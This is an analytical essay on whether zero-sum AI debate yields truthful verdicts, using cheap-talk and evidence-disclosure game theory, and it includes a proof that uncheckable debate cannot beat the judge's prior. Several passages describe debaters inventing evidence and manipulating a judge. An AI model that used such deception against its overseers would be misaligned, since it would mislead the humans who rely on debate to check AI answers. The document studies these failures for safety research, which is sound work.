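# Whether zero-sum debate between AI systems can yield truthful claims

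## The debate game and what would count as a truthful result

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily judge for themselves. Two systems, the debaters, argue before a human or a weaker model, which judges the debate and picks a winner. Whatever one debater gains, the other loses. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, set out the method, and most later theoretical work starts from that version.

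The debate proposal responds to a limit of training AI systems by human approval. A person who cannot program a simulated robot to do a backflip can still approve its better attempts, and a developer can train the system on those approvals. On harder tasks, the person can no longer recognise a good attempt. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, give the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. Some of its moves looked strange or wrong to human experts, so training it on their approval of each move would have taught it badly. Irving and colleagues suggest having a second system of similar ability point out flaws in the first one's answer. The first can reply, and the person only has to judge the exchange. In OpenAI's post announcing the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving compare the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury.

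### How a debate runs

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who has won.
5. The winner receives a reward and the loser an equal penalty, so each debater learns to maximise its chance of winning.

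Irving and colleagues suggest this instruction for the judge: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debate is needed only for training, so once training is over, a user can stop after the second step and take the answer.

The debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood, whereas a lawyer or competitive debater might. Irving and colleagues count this among the reasons for optimism. In the experiments they discuss, though, they assign one debater to be honest and the other to lie. They reason that if the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater free to choose would learn it.

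"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska". The other, Bob, answers "Bali", which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge favors Bali again. Because each statement can change the judge's mind, the debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would do so and resigns, rather than when the judge feels sure.

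Alice and Bob leave out some considerations relevant to the choice, such as Bali's beaches and the Alaskan summer. Strong debaters follow a single line of argument, each attacking the other's last point. If Alice had answered Bob's first move by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have conceded that Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska. Hawaii might be the best destination, but in that case she should have opened with it.

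The example depends on the judge being able to settle the last point by checking how long an expedited passport takes. If nobody could check, Bob would have reason to promise fast service and Alice to deny it, whether or not it existed.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and cheap talk

In the debate game, the state is the fact that the judge wants to know, such as which of two answers is correct. The debaters know the state unless otherwise noted. A game is zero-sum when one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Kovařík and Carey write this as u₂ = −u₁, where u₁ and u₂ are the debaters' payoffs. Saying that a debater "wants" to win means that training rewards it for winning.

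Suppose Debater 1 argues for answer A and Debater 2 for answer B. Each cell below gives the payoffs for Debater 1, Debater 2, and the judge, in that order.

| | Verdict for A | Verdict for B |
|---|---|---|
| **State: A is correct** | +1, −1, 1 | −1, +1, 0 |
| **State: B is correct** | +1, −1, 0 | −1, +1, 1 |

The debaters' payoffs add up to zero in every cell and depend only on the column. Debater 1 wants a verdict for A in both rows, which game theorists call having state-independent preferences. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, as in the model in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026). The debaters are therefore in a zero-sum game with each other, but neither is in one with the judge. The judge always wants the same verdict as one of the debaters, Debater 1 when A is correct and Debater 2 when B is correct, but does not know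 which one.

Sornwanee complains that Irving and colleagues mention only briefly that debate is zero-sum and never analyse the game. That is a little harsh, since they prove a theorem about optimal play before an idealised judge. But they do not give the judge a payoff or ask what a judge should believe after hearing a debater who wants to win.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the first player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. Kovařík and Carey use this fact to simplify debate. Once the question, the state and the two answers are fixed, the argument that follows is itself a zero-sum game in which both sides see every move, as in chess. Debaters who argue as well as possible can work out the value of this game in advance, so for them choosing an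 answer is like choosing a row or a column in a small table of these values.

Here is such a table with invented numbers. Suppose a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and when the answers differ, the debater defending the true one wins 80% of the time. That debater's expected payoff is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both give the same answer, each is equally likely to win, so the expected payoff is 0. Each cell shows Debater 1's payoff first.

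| | Debater 2 gives the true answer | Debater 2 gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 gives the true answer** | 0, 0 | +0.6, −0.6 |
| **Debater 1 gives the false answer** | −0.6, +0.6 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both debaters to give the true answer. A debater who switched to the false answer would go from 0 to −0.6, whereas if both gave false answers, either would gain 0.6 by switching to the true one. If the defender of the true answer instead wins only 30% of the time, because the false answer is easier to make convincing, that debater's expected payoff against a false answer becomes −0.4 and the opponent's becomes 0.4. The only equilibrium is then for both debaters to give the false answer. Both versions are zero-sum and have a value of 0 because they treat the two players alike. They differ in how often the judge sides with the truth when the answers differ,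 which the zero-sum rule does not determine.

Kovařík and Carey treat the judge as part of the game's rules, a fixed way of turning a transcript into a verdict. Economists who study communication usually model the listener as a player too, who knows what the speaker wants and discounts the message accordingly. Much of their work concerns cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, not binding and impossible to check.

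Cheap talk can be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company that must give Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one without knowing how able she is. If she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. They then change her payoffs so that the demanding job is worth 2 to her whatever her ability, while the undemanding job is worth 0 to her if she is able and 1 if she is not. Now she would claim high ability whether or not she had it, because she prefers the demanding job either way, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

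Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes for a course at MIT, gives two examples of games in which every equilibrium is uninformative. In the first, the speaker and the listener have exactly opposed interests. In the second, the speaker always wants the listener to take the same one of two actions. Debate resembles the second game. It differs from the first because it is zero-sum between the two speakers, not between a speaker and the listener. Wolitzky then asks whether competition between several speakers brings out more information than one speaker would give, which is the question that matters for debate.

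### Three senses of "truthful"

A debate could count as truthful in at least three ways. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the "debate error", the distance between the winning answer and the true one, is zero in every equilibrium and every possible state. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a set of debate rules succeeds if, in every equilibrium, the answering debater is right on almost all questions of the kind it trains on. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes rules meant to give a stronger guarantee, that honesty is the best strategy on each individual question.

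In the second sense, the statements that the debaters make along the way are true. In the third, the judge ends up better informed than before. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, give a measure for this last sense. They write Y for the correct answer, M for the debaters' messages and X₀ for what the judge had to go on already, and ask whether

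I(Y; M | X₀) > 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already has X₀ can learn about the answer from the messages. It is zero when, given X₀, the probability of each possible message is the same whatever the answer is. Because it depends on these probabilities across many debates, it cannot be determined from a single transcript.

These can differ. For example, a traveller wants to know whether a guesthouse is open this week. She hasn't seen its calendar, but two debaters have. She does know that 90 of the 100 guesthouses in the region are open.

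Suppose first that the guesthouse is open, and the debater who says so invents a telephone call to the owner as evidence. The traveller ignores both debaters and gives the verdict to "open" because 90 in 100 guesthouses in the region are open. The winning answer is true, but the evidence offered for it was false, and she has learned nothing from the debate. If she judges every guesthouse in the region this way, she will be right 90 times out of 100. That could look like a good record for debate, even though she would have done just as well without it.

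Suppose instead that the guesthouse is closed. One debater argues for "open" and correctly says that it took guests last week and that its website still lists prices. The other says, also correctly, that the shutters are down, but the traveller gives this little weight and decides for "open". The verdict is wrong even though every statement was true. Similarly, in the 2018 paper's image experiment, the liar won some of the games although the debaters could show the judge only genuine pixels.

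For the third case, suppose that debates reveal a genuine notice on the door whenever there is one. Of the 90 open guesthouses, 9 have such a notice, and of the 10 closed ones, 6 do. A traveller who sees the notice should lower her confidence that the place is open from 90% to 60%, since 9 of the 15 guesthouses with notices are open. If there is no notice, she should raise it to about 95%. She is better informed either way, which could matter a good deal if she is deciding whether to book a second room elsewhere. But her best verdict is "open" whether or not there is a notice, so the information she gets as the judge doesn't make her verdicts more accurate, and she is still right about 90 guesthouses in 100.

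*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a correct verdict does not settle what else a debate transcript conveys.

Each debater wants the judge to side with it, whatever the truth is. If it can say anything without penalty and the judge cannot check its statements, the judge has no reason to believe it, and a second debater who wants the opposite verdict is no more credible. Chen and colleagues treat competitive debate as a cheap-talk game and find that it always has a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. Rivalry alone therefore does not guarantee that the judge does any better. This is a worst case, and they regard it as compatible with experiments in which debate did inform the judge. Irving and colleagues hope for a stronger result, that in every equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can.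 They base this hope on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also accept that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

The second sense of "truthful" matters less to a judge who only wants a correct verdict, because a false statement does little harm if the opponent exposes it, and true statements can mislead. From here on, a result counts as truthful if the true answer wins and the judge knows more about the state than before the debate (the first and third senses).

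## Why free, uncheckable talk tells the judge nothing

### One speaker and one listener

The standard model of cheap talk comes from a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A speaker knows some fact and sends a message about it to a listener, who then takes an action that affects them both.

Farrell and Rabin adapt the model to Sally, their job applicant. Her ability can now lie anywhere on a scale, and the company sets both her pay and her workload by how able it believes she is. She wants the company to overestimate her a little, so that she earns more, but not so much that she ends up in a job she can't do. If her true ability is t, she would most like the company to believe it is t + b. The company knows b, her bias.

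Exact claims cannot be credible here. If the company believed whatever number Sally gave, she would add b to the true number. If it subtracted some amount c from her claim, she would add b + c. But Farrell and Rabin point out that vague claims can still be credible. When the company only draws one of a few conclusions about her, the smallest exaggeration available to Sally may be larger than she wants.

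Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and her bias is 10, meaning she wants the company's estimate to be 10 points above her true ability. She and the company each lose the square of the distance between the company's estimate and the estimate they wanted. Sally says either "below 30" or "above 30", and the company takes the midpoint of that range, 15 or 65, as its estimate. If her ability is 20, she wants an estimate of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she truthfully says "below 30". If her ability is 50, she wants 60 and truthfully says "above 30". If her ability is exactly 30, she wants 40, which is 25 away from both estimates, so she does not mind which claim she makes.

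For this version of the model, Wolitzky gives the rule that the cut-off points θ₁, θ₂ and so on must obey:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b.

Each range must be 4b longer than the one below it, so fewer ranges fit on the scale when the bias is larger. The rule gives these results for Sally, where the typical error is the root-mean-square distance between the company's estimate and her true ability.

| Sally's bias | Most informative claims she can credibly make | Company's typical error |
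|---|---|---|
| 0 | Her exact ability | 0 |
| 5 | 0–13, 13–47 or 47–100 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 0–30 or 30–100 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 0–10 or 10–100 | 24.7 |
| 25 or more | None | 28.9 |

This is a simple case of Crawford and Sobel's main result. As the speaker's and listener's interests move further apart, even the most informative messages become less precise, and beyond some point they carry no information.

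Babbling is an equilibrium even when interests coincide. If the company ignores Sally, she has no reason to choose one message over another, and if her messages are arbitrary, the company is right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin call this equilibrium "absurd" when the two share a language and she has no reason to lie. So Chen and colleagues' finding that competitive debate always has a babbling equilibrium is not very worrying by itself. It would be more serious if debate had no better equilibrium.

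Free, uncheckable talk between pure opponents tells the listener nothing. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) explains that if the listener could do better by responding to a message, that response would by definition make the speaker worse off, so the speaker would not send the message. Talk is also uninformative when the speaker wants the same one of two actions whatever the truth is, as Sally did when she preferred the demanding job either way. The same applies to an AI system in consultancy, which argues alone for the answer it was given.

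### An ally the judge cannot recognise

The debaters are opponents of each other and not of the judge, so the result about pure opponents does not apply. This does not help the judge much, because although one debater is always on the judge's side, the judge would have to know the answer already to tell which one.

Two rival debaters might still reveal together what neither would reveal alone. For example, a judge might reward concessions, cross-examine both sides or rule against a debater that contradicts itself. Checking such schemes one at a time would never rule out all of them, so the argument has to cover every way of judging at once.

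### The two-debater result

Let Debater 1 always argue for answer A and Debater 2 for answer B, and let p be the probability that A is correct. Both debaters know which answer is correct. Fix any judging rule, meaning any procedure that takes the transcript and gives Debater 1 some chance of winning. The rule can include coin tosses and questions to the debaters.

1. A plan for a debater lists what it will say at every point, given everything said so far. Since messages are free and nobody can check them, each debater has the same plans open to it whether A or B is correct.
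2. Once each debater has picked a plan, the judging rule fixes Debater 1's chance of winning. The same pair of plans gives the same chance in both states, because the judge sees only the words.
3. The debaters therefore play the same zero-sum game in both states. By the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, such a game has a value as long as the numbers of messages and rounds are finite. Here that means there is a number v such that Debater 1 can win with probability at least v however Debater 2 plays, and Debater 2 can keep it from doing any better. In every equilibrium Debater 1 wins with probability v.
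4. If A is correct, the verdict is right when Debater 1 wins, which has probability v. If B is correct, the verdict is right when Debater 2 wins, which has probability 1 − v.

The judge's accuracy is therefore

pv + (1 − p)(1 − v).

This is an average of p and 1 − p, weighted by v and 1 − v, so it cannot exceed the larger of p and 1 − p. A judge can reach that larger value without any debate by always choosing the answer that was initially more likely.

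The result follows easily from the minimax theorem, but it can also be shown without the theorem. When B is correct, Debater 1 can repeat word for word the case it would have made if A were correct. When A is correct, Debater 2 can likewise repeat the case it would have made if B were correct. So neither debater has to do worse when it is defending a falsehood.

Suppose Debater 1 always argues for "open" in the region where 90 of 100 guesthouses are open. If the judging rule gives Debater 1 an 80% chance of winning, the judge is right for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the guesthouses. At a 50% chance, the judge is right for half of them. The judge reaches 90% only if Debater 1 always wins, which amounts to the judge always saying "open".

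Committing in advance to a way of responding does not help the judge here, because the bound holds for every rule the judge could commit to. Commitment does matter in many other models of communication. Wolitzky notes that a listener who can commit can bring about more outcomes than one who cannot.

The messages may still carry a little information. If the judge is going to say "open" regardless, Debater 1 could talk about the weather more often when the guesthouse really is open, and an attentive judge could then become slightly more or less confident. But the judge could never use this to improve the verdict, and Debater 1 has no reason to keep doing it.

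### A judge who trusts concessions

Suppose the judge lets each debater either maintain its answer or concede. If exactly one concedes, the other wins. Otherwise the judge tosses a coin. Debater 1's chances of winning are as follows.

| | Debater 2 maintains | Debater 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 maintains** | 1/2 | 1 |
| **Debater 1 concedes** | 0 | 1/2 |

If the debaters were honest, the judge would always be right under this rule, because the debater with the false answer would always concede. But that debater can raise its chance of winning from 0 to 1/2 by maintaining its answer. In both states, maintaining is better than conceding whatever the opponent does. Both debaters therefore maintain their answers, v is 1/2, and the judge is right half the time, whatever p is. In the guesthouse region, the judge would judge 50 guesthouses correctly, but could have judged 90 correctly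 by ignoring the debaters.

Suppose the judge now holds ten rounds, cross-examines both debaters and rules against anyone caught in a contradiction. The plans become much longer and more numerous, but the same plans are still available in both states. A debater whose claims nobody can check can lie without contradicting itself. If the guesthouse is closed, Debater 1 can still describe a telephone call to the owner and answer every further question about it, exactly as it would have if the guesthouse were open and the call had taken place.

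Extra rounds can help when a speaker's interests depend on the truth. Wolitzky describes an example from a 2004 paper by Krishna and Morgan. On Sally's scale, with a bias of 10, Sally first says whether her ability is above 20. If she says it is, a public lottery gives her a 5/9 chance of being allowed to say whether it is also above 40. If she loses the lottery, the company knows only that her ability is between 20 and 100 and puts it at 60.

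An applicant of ability 20 would like an estimate of 30. If she admits to being in the lower range, she gets an estimate of 10, which is 20 too low, and loses 20² = 400. If she claims the higher range, she has a 5/9 chance of an estimate of 30 and a 4/9 chance of an estimate of 60, which is 30 too high, so her average loss is (4/9) × 30² = 400. The two choices are equally bad for her, but the gamble is worse for weaker applicants, so they admit to the lower range. Krishna and Morgan show that this arrangement is better for both sides than anything a single round can achieve. It works because the gamble is worse for some applicants than for others. A debater who only wants to win faces the same gamble whatever the truth is, so the judge cannot use it to tell who is being truthful.

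### What the result depends on

The argument has five premises.

1. The debaters care only about the verdict.
2. Every message is available in every state.
3. Each message costs the same in every state.
4. The verdict depends on nothing but the messages.
5. The debaters play optimally.

The first four make the game the same in both states. We need the fifth to get from the game's value to what happens when the debaters play it. So if the debaters play well, any remedy has to make the game differ between states.

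Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move was good, but can let two copies of the program play on from that move and count the score at the end. The score is informative because different positions have different values. A debate about a fact that nobody can check is more like a game of Go that starts from the same position whatever the question was, so its result gives the judge no information about the answer.

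Each of the first four premises can fail, and the game changes if one does. A debater might benefit from the judge being right. A debater might be able to produce a document that exists only if its answer is true. Wolitzky separates models of "hard" information from cheap talk by whether the available messages depend on the state in this way. Lying might take more effort than telling the truth, or bring a penalty. The judge might test a claim, or already know something relevant to it.

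In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) model two groups on the brink of conflict. They find that cheap talk is uninformative under standard assumptions but becomes partly informative once the cost of a message differs even slightly between peaceful and aggressive senders.

If the fifth premise fails, debaters can play differently in different states even when the rules of the game stay the same. For example, a debater might be worse at arguing for false claims.

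The result also assumes that both debaters know the state. Suppose instead that each privately holds a digit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that answer A is correct when the digits match. Neither debater can tell from its own digit which answer is correct, so a lie is as likely to hurt it as to help. Both might as well report their digits truthfully, and a judge who compares the reports will then be right every time. Once either debater learns the other's digit, it again has a reason to lie.

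### Debaters who choose their own answers

So far each debater has had a fixed side. In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers, so each one aims only to have its answer win, whether that answer is A or B.

Speakers like this can sometimes be informative. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller only wants a sale and does not care which good the buyer takes. The value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects each good to be worth 1/2 and buys with probability 1/2. If the seller names the better good and the buyer believes it, the buyer expects that good to be worth 2/3 and buys with probability 2/3. The seller gains nothing by naming the worse good.

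If the judge in a debate picks the winner by coin toss, whatever the debaters answer, then it is an equilibrium for both to give the true answer, because neither can gain by changing its answer. Anyone who reads their answers then learns the truth. But both giving the same false answer is also an equilibrium, and the rewards don't favor one over the other.

Wolitzky doubts that informative equilibria of this kind are robust. They require a speaker to vary its messages with a fact it does not care about, and even a slight preference about something else would probably decide what it said. A trained debater could easily have such a preference, perhaps for answers that are quicker to explain.

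The judge's expectations can also make the debate uninformative. Suppose that when the answers differ, the judge sides with the one that seemed more likely beforehand. Each debater then does better by giving that answer, whatever the true state and whatever its opponent says. Both will give it, so the judge's accuracy is again the larger of p and 1 − p.

### Why two biased experts can do better

A listener can sometimes learn the full truth from two competing speakers whose interests differ from the listener's, even when their talk is free and uncheckable. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg, 2021) credits this result to Krishna and Morgan (2001) and Battaglini (2002). At first sight, it conflicts with the two-debater result.

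Battaglini's construction needs a state with at least two dimensions. For example, a town council might have to decide how much to spend on roads and how much on schools. One expert always wants the council to spend 10 million more on roads than would be best, but agrees with it about schools. A second expert always wants it to spend 10 million too much on schools, but agrees with it about roads. If the council asks the first expert only about schools and the second only about roads, neither gains by lying, and together they reveal both figures.

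This works because what each expert wants depends on the state. If the schools need more money, the roads expert wants them to have more. The council can therefore find a question on which it and the expert agree, even though the expert is biased on another. There is no such question for a debater assigned to answer A, because it wants a verdict for A whether or not A is correct. The method also requires that the two experts' biases not lie along a single line. In a debate they must, because the only choice is between a verdict for A and a verdict for B, and the debaters want opposite verdicts.

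Even with suitable experts, Battaglini's construction relies on there being no limit to the possible states and actions, according to a 2008 paper by Ambrus and Takahashi that Wolitzky describes. If the town has a fixed total budget, the roads expert may understate what the schools need to leave more money for roads. Wolitzky thinks it more realistic to expect several speakers to reveal part of the information, but says there seems to be little work on that case.

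Another way to get two experts to tell the truth is what Wolitzky calls "shooting the senders". Each expert reports what it knows. If the reports agree, the listener acts on them. If they disagree, the listener takes an action that both experts dislike. As long as that action is bad enough for both in every state, neither expert wants to cause a disagreement, so truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

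A judge who can only pick a winner cannot punish both debaters for disagreeing. Ambrus and Takahashi's general condition for full revelation requires that, for each pair of conflicting reports, the judge have a response that leaves the liar no better off than honesty would have, whichever debater is lying. Suppose Debater 1 reports A and Debater 2 reports B. If A is correct, Debater 2 is lying. Honestly reporting A would have made Debater 2 certain to lose, so the judge's response to the disagreement must do the same. If B is correct, the response must make Debater 1 certain to lose. The judge cannot tell these cases apart and cannot make both debaters lose, so the condition fails.

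The zero-sum rule makes things worse for the judge here. It also matters in the third step of the two-debater argument. A game that isn't zero-sum can have several equilibria that give Debater 1 different chances of winning, and the debaters might play one when A is correct and another when B is. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives Debater 1 the same chance of winning, so that chance can't depend on which answer is correct.

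Talk can still be informative when senders compete to be chosen. Banerjee and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Li and others in which two senders each know their own quality and a receiver picks one of them. Each sender wants the receiver to pick a good sender, but also gets a bonus for being picked. In equilibrium, the senders truthfully report which range their quality falls in, much as Sally does. But if they got only the bonus, each would send whichever message was most likely to get it picked, whatever its quality.

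### The tug-of-war objection

Some informal doubts about AI debate come close to the two-debater result. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, May 2025) sets out what a developer would need to show to rely on a system trained by debate. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where the paper was written, also published a version as a forum post. One commenter on the post found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would end up conveying subtle truths to the judge, and thought a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" was more likely.

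The objection relies on the debaters caring only about winning and playing very well. It also relies on manipulation working as well for the false answer as for the true one. That requires the remaining premises: both sides can use the same tricks, the tricks are equally hard to use whichever answer is true, and only the debaters' words affect the verdict. If all the premises hold, the two-debater result supports the objection. The result covers any judging rule, including that of a judge with exploitable habits, so how often Debater 1 wins will depend on which answer is easier to persuade the judge of, not on which is true.

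An honest debater's accusations of trickery help the judge find the truth only if the judge can tell sound accusations from unsound ones. A dishonest debater can also accuse an honest one of trickery, so the judge needs some way to check accusations besides the debaters' word.

One of the post's authors gave a different reply. In recursive debate, the debaters break an argument into smaller and smaller claims, so a debater cannot bury a weak point among many others and can lose because of a single inconsistency or manipulative move. The author thought this made honesty more likely to win than in human debates, but was unsure whether it would work and wanted to see it tested on models that are better at debating.

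I think this reply is weaker than it looks where claims are uncheckable, since a false story can then be perfectly consistent.

 

It relies on what UK AISI's post of the same name calls "good human input", the assumption that people's judgments reliably reward correct answers on the questions that reach them. If the judge gets the small claims right, the verdict depends on something besides the debaters' messages, and the game differs between states. The post also assumes a system that is "not extremely superhuman", whereas the commenter expected little time to pass between AI good enough to help with research and radically superhuman AI. The stronger the debaters are, the harder it is to assume that they cannot talk a judge out of a correct judgment on a small claim.

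## Claims that can be proved or disproved before the judge

The two-debater result does not allow for evidence. But a debater can produce a guest register with last night's entries only if the guesthouse took guests last night. If the judge telephones the guesthouse, the verdict depends on the owner's answer as well as the debaters' statements.

### Why silence can give the answer away

Economists often start with a single speaker. In a disclosure game, the speaker can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a well-known version in 1981. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. His commission rises with the amount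 he sells, so he wants the buyer to think well of the product whatever its quality. If he could freely misreport the data, the buyer could learn nothing from what he said.

Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, ran a simple game of this kind in a laboratory. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reveals it or stays silent. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a closer guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. In theory, the sender should reveal any number above 1, for the following reason.

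1. Suppose every sender stays silent. The receiver's best guess is the average, 3, so a sender with a 4 or a 5 would do better to reveal it.
2. Once those senders reveal their numbers, silence can only mean 1, 2 or 3, and the best guess falls to 2. A sender with a 3 now does better to reveal it.
3. Silence then means 1 or 2, and the best guess is 1.5, so a sender with a 2 reveals it too.
4. Only senders with a 1 have no reason to speak, so the receiver takes silence to mean 1.

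The receiver always learns the number, even though the sender only wants a high guess. Milgrom calls the receiver's attitude "extreme skepticism", meaning that the receiver assumes a speaker withholds information only if it is very unfavorable.

The receiver has to know that the sender has proof to withhold. Suppose half of all senders have no way to prove their number. A silent sender may then have no proof, and the average number among silent senders settles at about 2.6. Senders who could prove that they have a 1 or a 2 therefore do better by staying silent.

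The receiver also has to work all this out, and Sheth's 173 participants only partly did. Sheth tested one version with a single sender and another with two senders, each with their own number. In the second version, the receiver chose a favorite, and the computer then picked which sender earned money that round, with a 75% chance of picking the favorite. The table shows the share of senders who revealed each number.

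| Sender's number | One sender | Two competing senders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 71% | 85% |
| 4 | 91% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | 98% |

In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should reveal it. When there was only one sender, three quarters of those with a 2 stayed silent. Receivers underestimated how often senders revealed middling and high numbers, so they guessed too high when a sender stayed silent. Competition between senders did not significantly change these guesses, but receivers earned more because senders revealed more.

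Unlike debaters, Sheth's competing senders both wanted high guesses, and neither knew the other's number, so a sender with a 1 had no opponent who could reveal it.

### What an opponent adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, ask whether competition between parties who want to influence a decision brings out all the relevant information. In their model, speakers can be vague but cannot make false statements. Banerjee and colleagues explain that a speaker can create uncertainty only by naming a set of possibilities that includes the truth.

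A strategically sophisticated listener who knows which variables matter and what the parties want may not need competition to learn the truth, because unravelling can be enough to reveal it. For a listener who lacks these advantages, competition is not enough in general, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

A variant of Sheth's game shows why. Two parties know the same number and each can prove it, but one wants a high guess and the other a low one. The receiver is naive and guesses 3 unless somebody reveals the number. If it is 4 or 5, the party that wants a high guess reveals it. If it is 1 or 2, the other party does. If it is 3, neither gains by revealing it, but the receiver guesses 3 anyway. The receiver is therefore always right without having to consider either party's motives.

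The receiver does not need a sensible starting guess either. If the guess were 4.5, one party would reveal a 5 and the other would reveal anything lower. But if both parties wanted a high guess, neither would reveal a 1 or a 2, and the naive receiver would keep guessing 3. Adding more speakers with the same interest would not help. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, more speakers can even hurt in some settings, because each may reveal less.

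Milgrom and Roberts's condition for full revelation, as Gentzkow and Kamenica restate it, is that in each state some sender wants that state to be known. A debate between two fixed answers meets this condition by design, because one debater always has the true answer. With only cheap talk, that debater could not prove that answer.

The debaters may not have equally good evidence. Suppose they disagree about whether a guesthouse took guests last night. The register can prove that it did, but nothing can prove that it didn't. A naive judge draws no conclusions from a debater's silence. If this judge starts out believing there were guests when there were none, the honest debater has no evidence to correct the mistake. If the judge starts out believing there were none, the debater arguing that there were guests will produce the register whenever it has entries, so the judge will always be right.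 A naive judge therefore has to put the burden of proof on the side that could prove its claim if the claim were true.

### When nobody can prove the whole truth

Debaters often have evidence that rules out some possibilities without settling the question. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) examines when a judge can still reach the truth while knowing very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. An earlier working paper, *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992), studies speakers whose payoffs, like debaters', depend on the decision but not on what they know. Lipman and Seppi mention trials and political debates as examples.

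In *Language and Economics*, Lipman (2002) explains the main idea with a judge who has to set damages at the right figure between 1 and 1,000. The claimant wants the highest possible figure and has no evidence. The defendant wants the lowest possible figure and can disprove any wrong figure, but cannot prove which one is right.

If the judge hears only from the defendant, who presents two pieces of evidence, 998 figures are still possible. Suppose instead that the claimant first names a figure and the defendant then replies. The judge accepts the figure unless the defendant refutes it, in which case the judge awards the lowest amount. The claimant can then do no better than to name the true figure, which the defendant cannot refute, so the judge always awards the right amount. Lipman points out that the judge is better off with this one unsupported claim and a reply than with 500 pieces of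 evidence from the defendant.

Lipman and Seppi generalise this into a rule that Lipman calls "believe unless refuted". In Lipman's simplified version, all the debaters have access to the same evidence. They speak in turn, and each gets at least one turn whatever the others say. A debater names a state and presents a piece of evidence. If the evidence meets a certain burden of proof, the judge accepts the claim until another debater refutes it and supports a different one. The last claim the judge accepts becomes the conclusion.

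The conditions use two sets. M(s) is the set of all pieces of evidence available in state s. B(s), the burden of proof for s, contains those pieces in M(s) that do not belong to M(s′) for any state s′ whose evidence set is strictly smaller than M(s) and lies inside it. The evidence satisfies refutability if the following holds for every two different states s and s′:

if M(s) ⊄ M(s′), then B(s) ⊈ M(s′).

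Here ⊄ means "is not a strict subset of" and ⊈ means "is not a subset of". In words, either everything available in s is also available in s′, along with something more, or some piece of evidence both meets the burden of proof for s and shows that the state is not s′.

The debaters' preferences must also conflict. For any two conclusions that would lead the judge to act differently, one debater must strictly prefer the first and another must strictly prefer the second. If both conditions hold and the judge uses the rule, the judge infers the true state in every equilibrium.

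One of Lipman's examples of evidence that satisfies refutability concerns a company's profits. Suppose they are 1, 2 or 3 million. Debaters can show that the company earned certain profits but not that it has no others hidden.

| True profits | Available evidence, M(s) | Burden of proof, B(s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Receipts for 1 million | Receipts for 1 million |
| 2 million | Receipts for 1 or 2 million | Receipts for 2 million |
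| 3 million | Receipts for 1, 2 or 3 million | Receipts for 3 million |

Suppose the true figure is 2 million, and Debater 1 wants the judge to settle on a high figure while Debater 2 wants a low one. If Debater 1 could claim 3 million without receipts, Debater 2 could never refute it, because no receipt can prove that other profits don't exist. The burden of proof prevents this by requiring receipts for the full amount claimed. If Debater 2 claims 1 million and shows receipts for it, Debater 1 can claim 2 million and show receipts for that. Nobody can refute Debater 1's claim, so the judge accepts the true figure.

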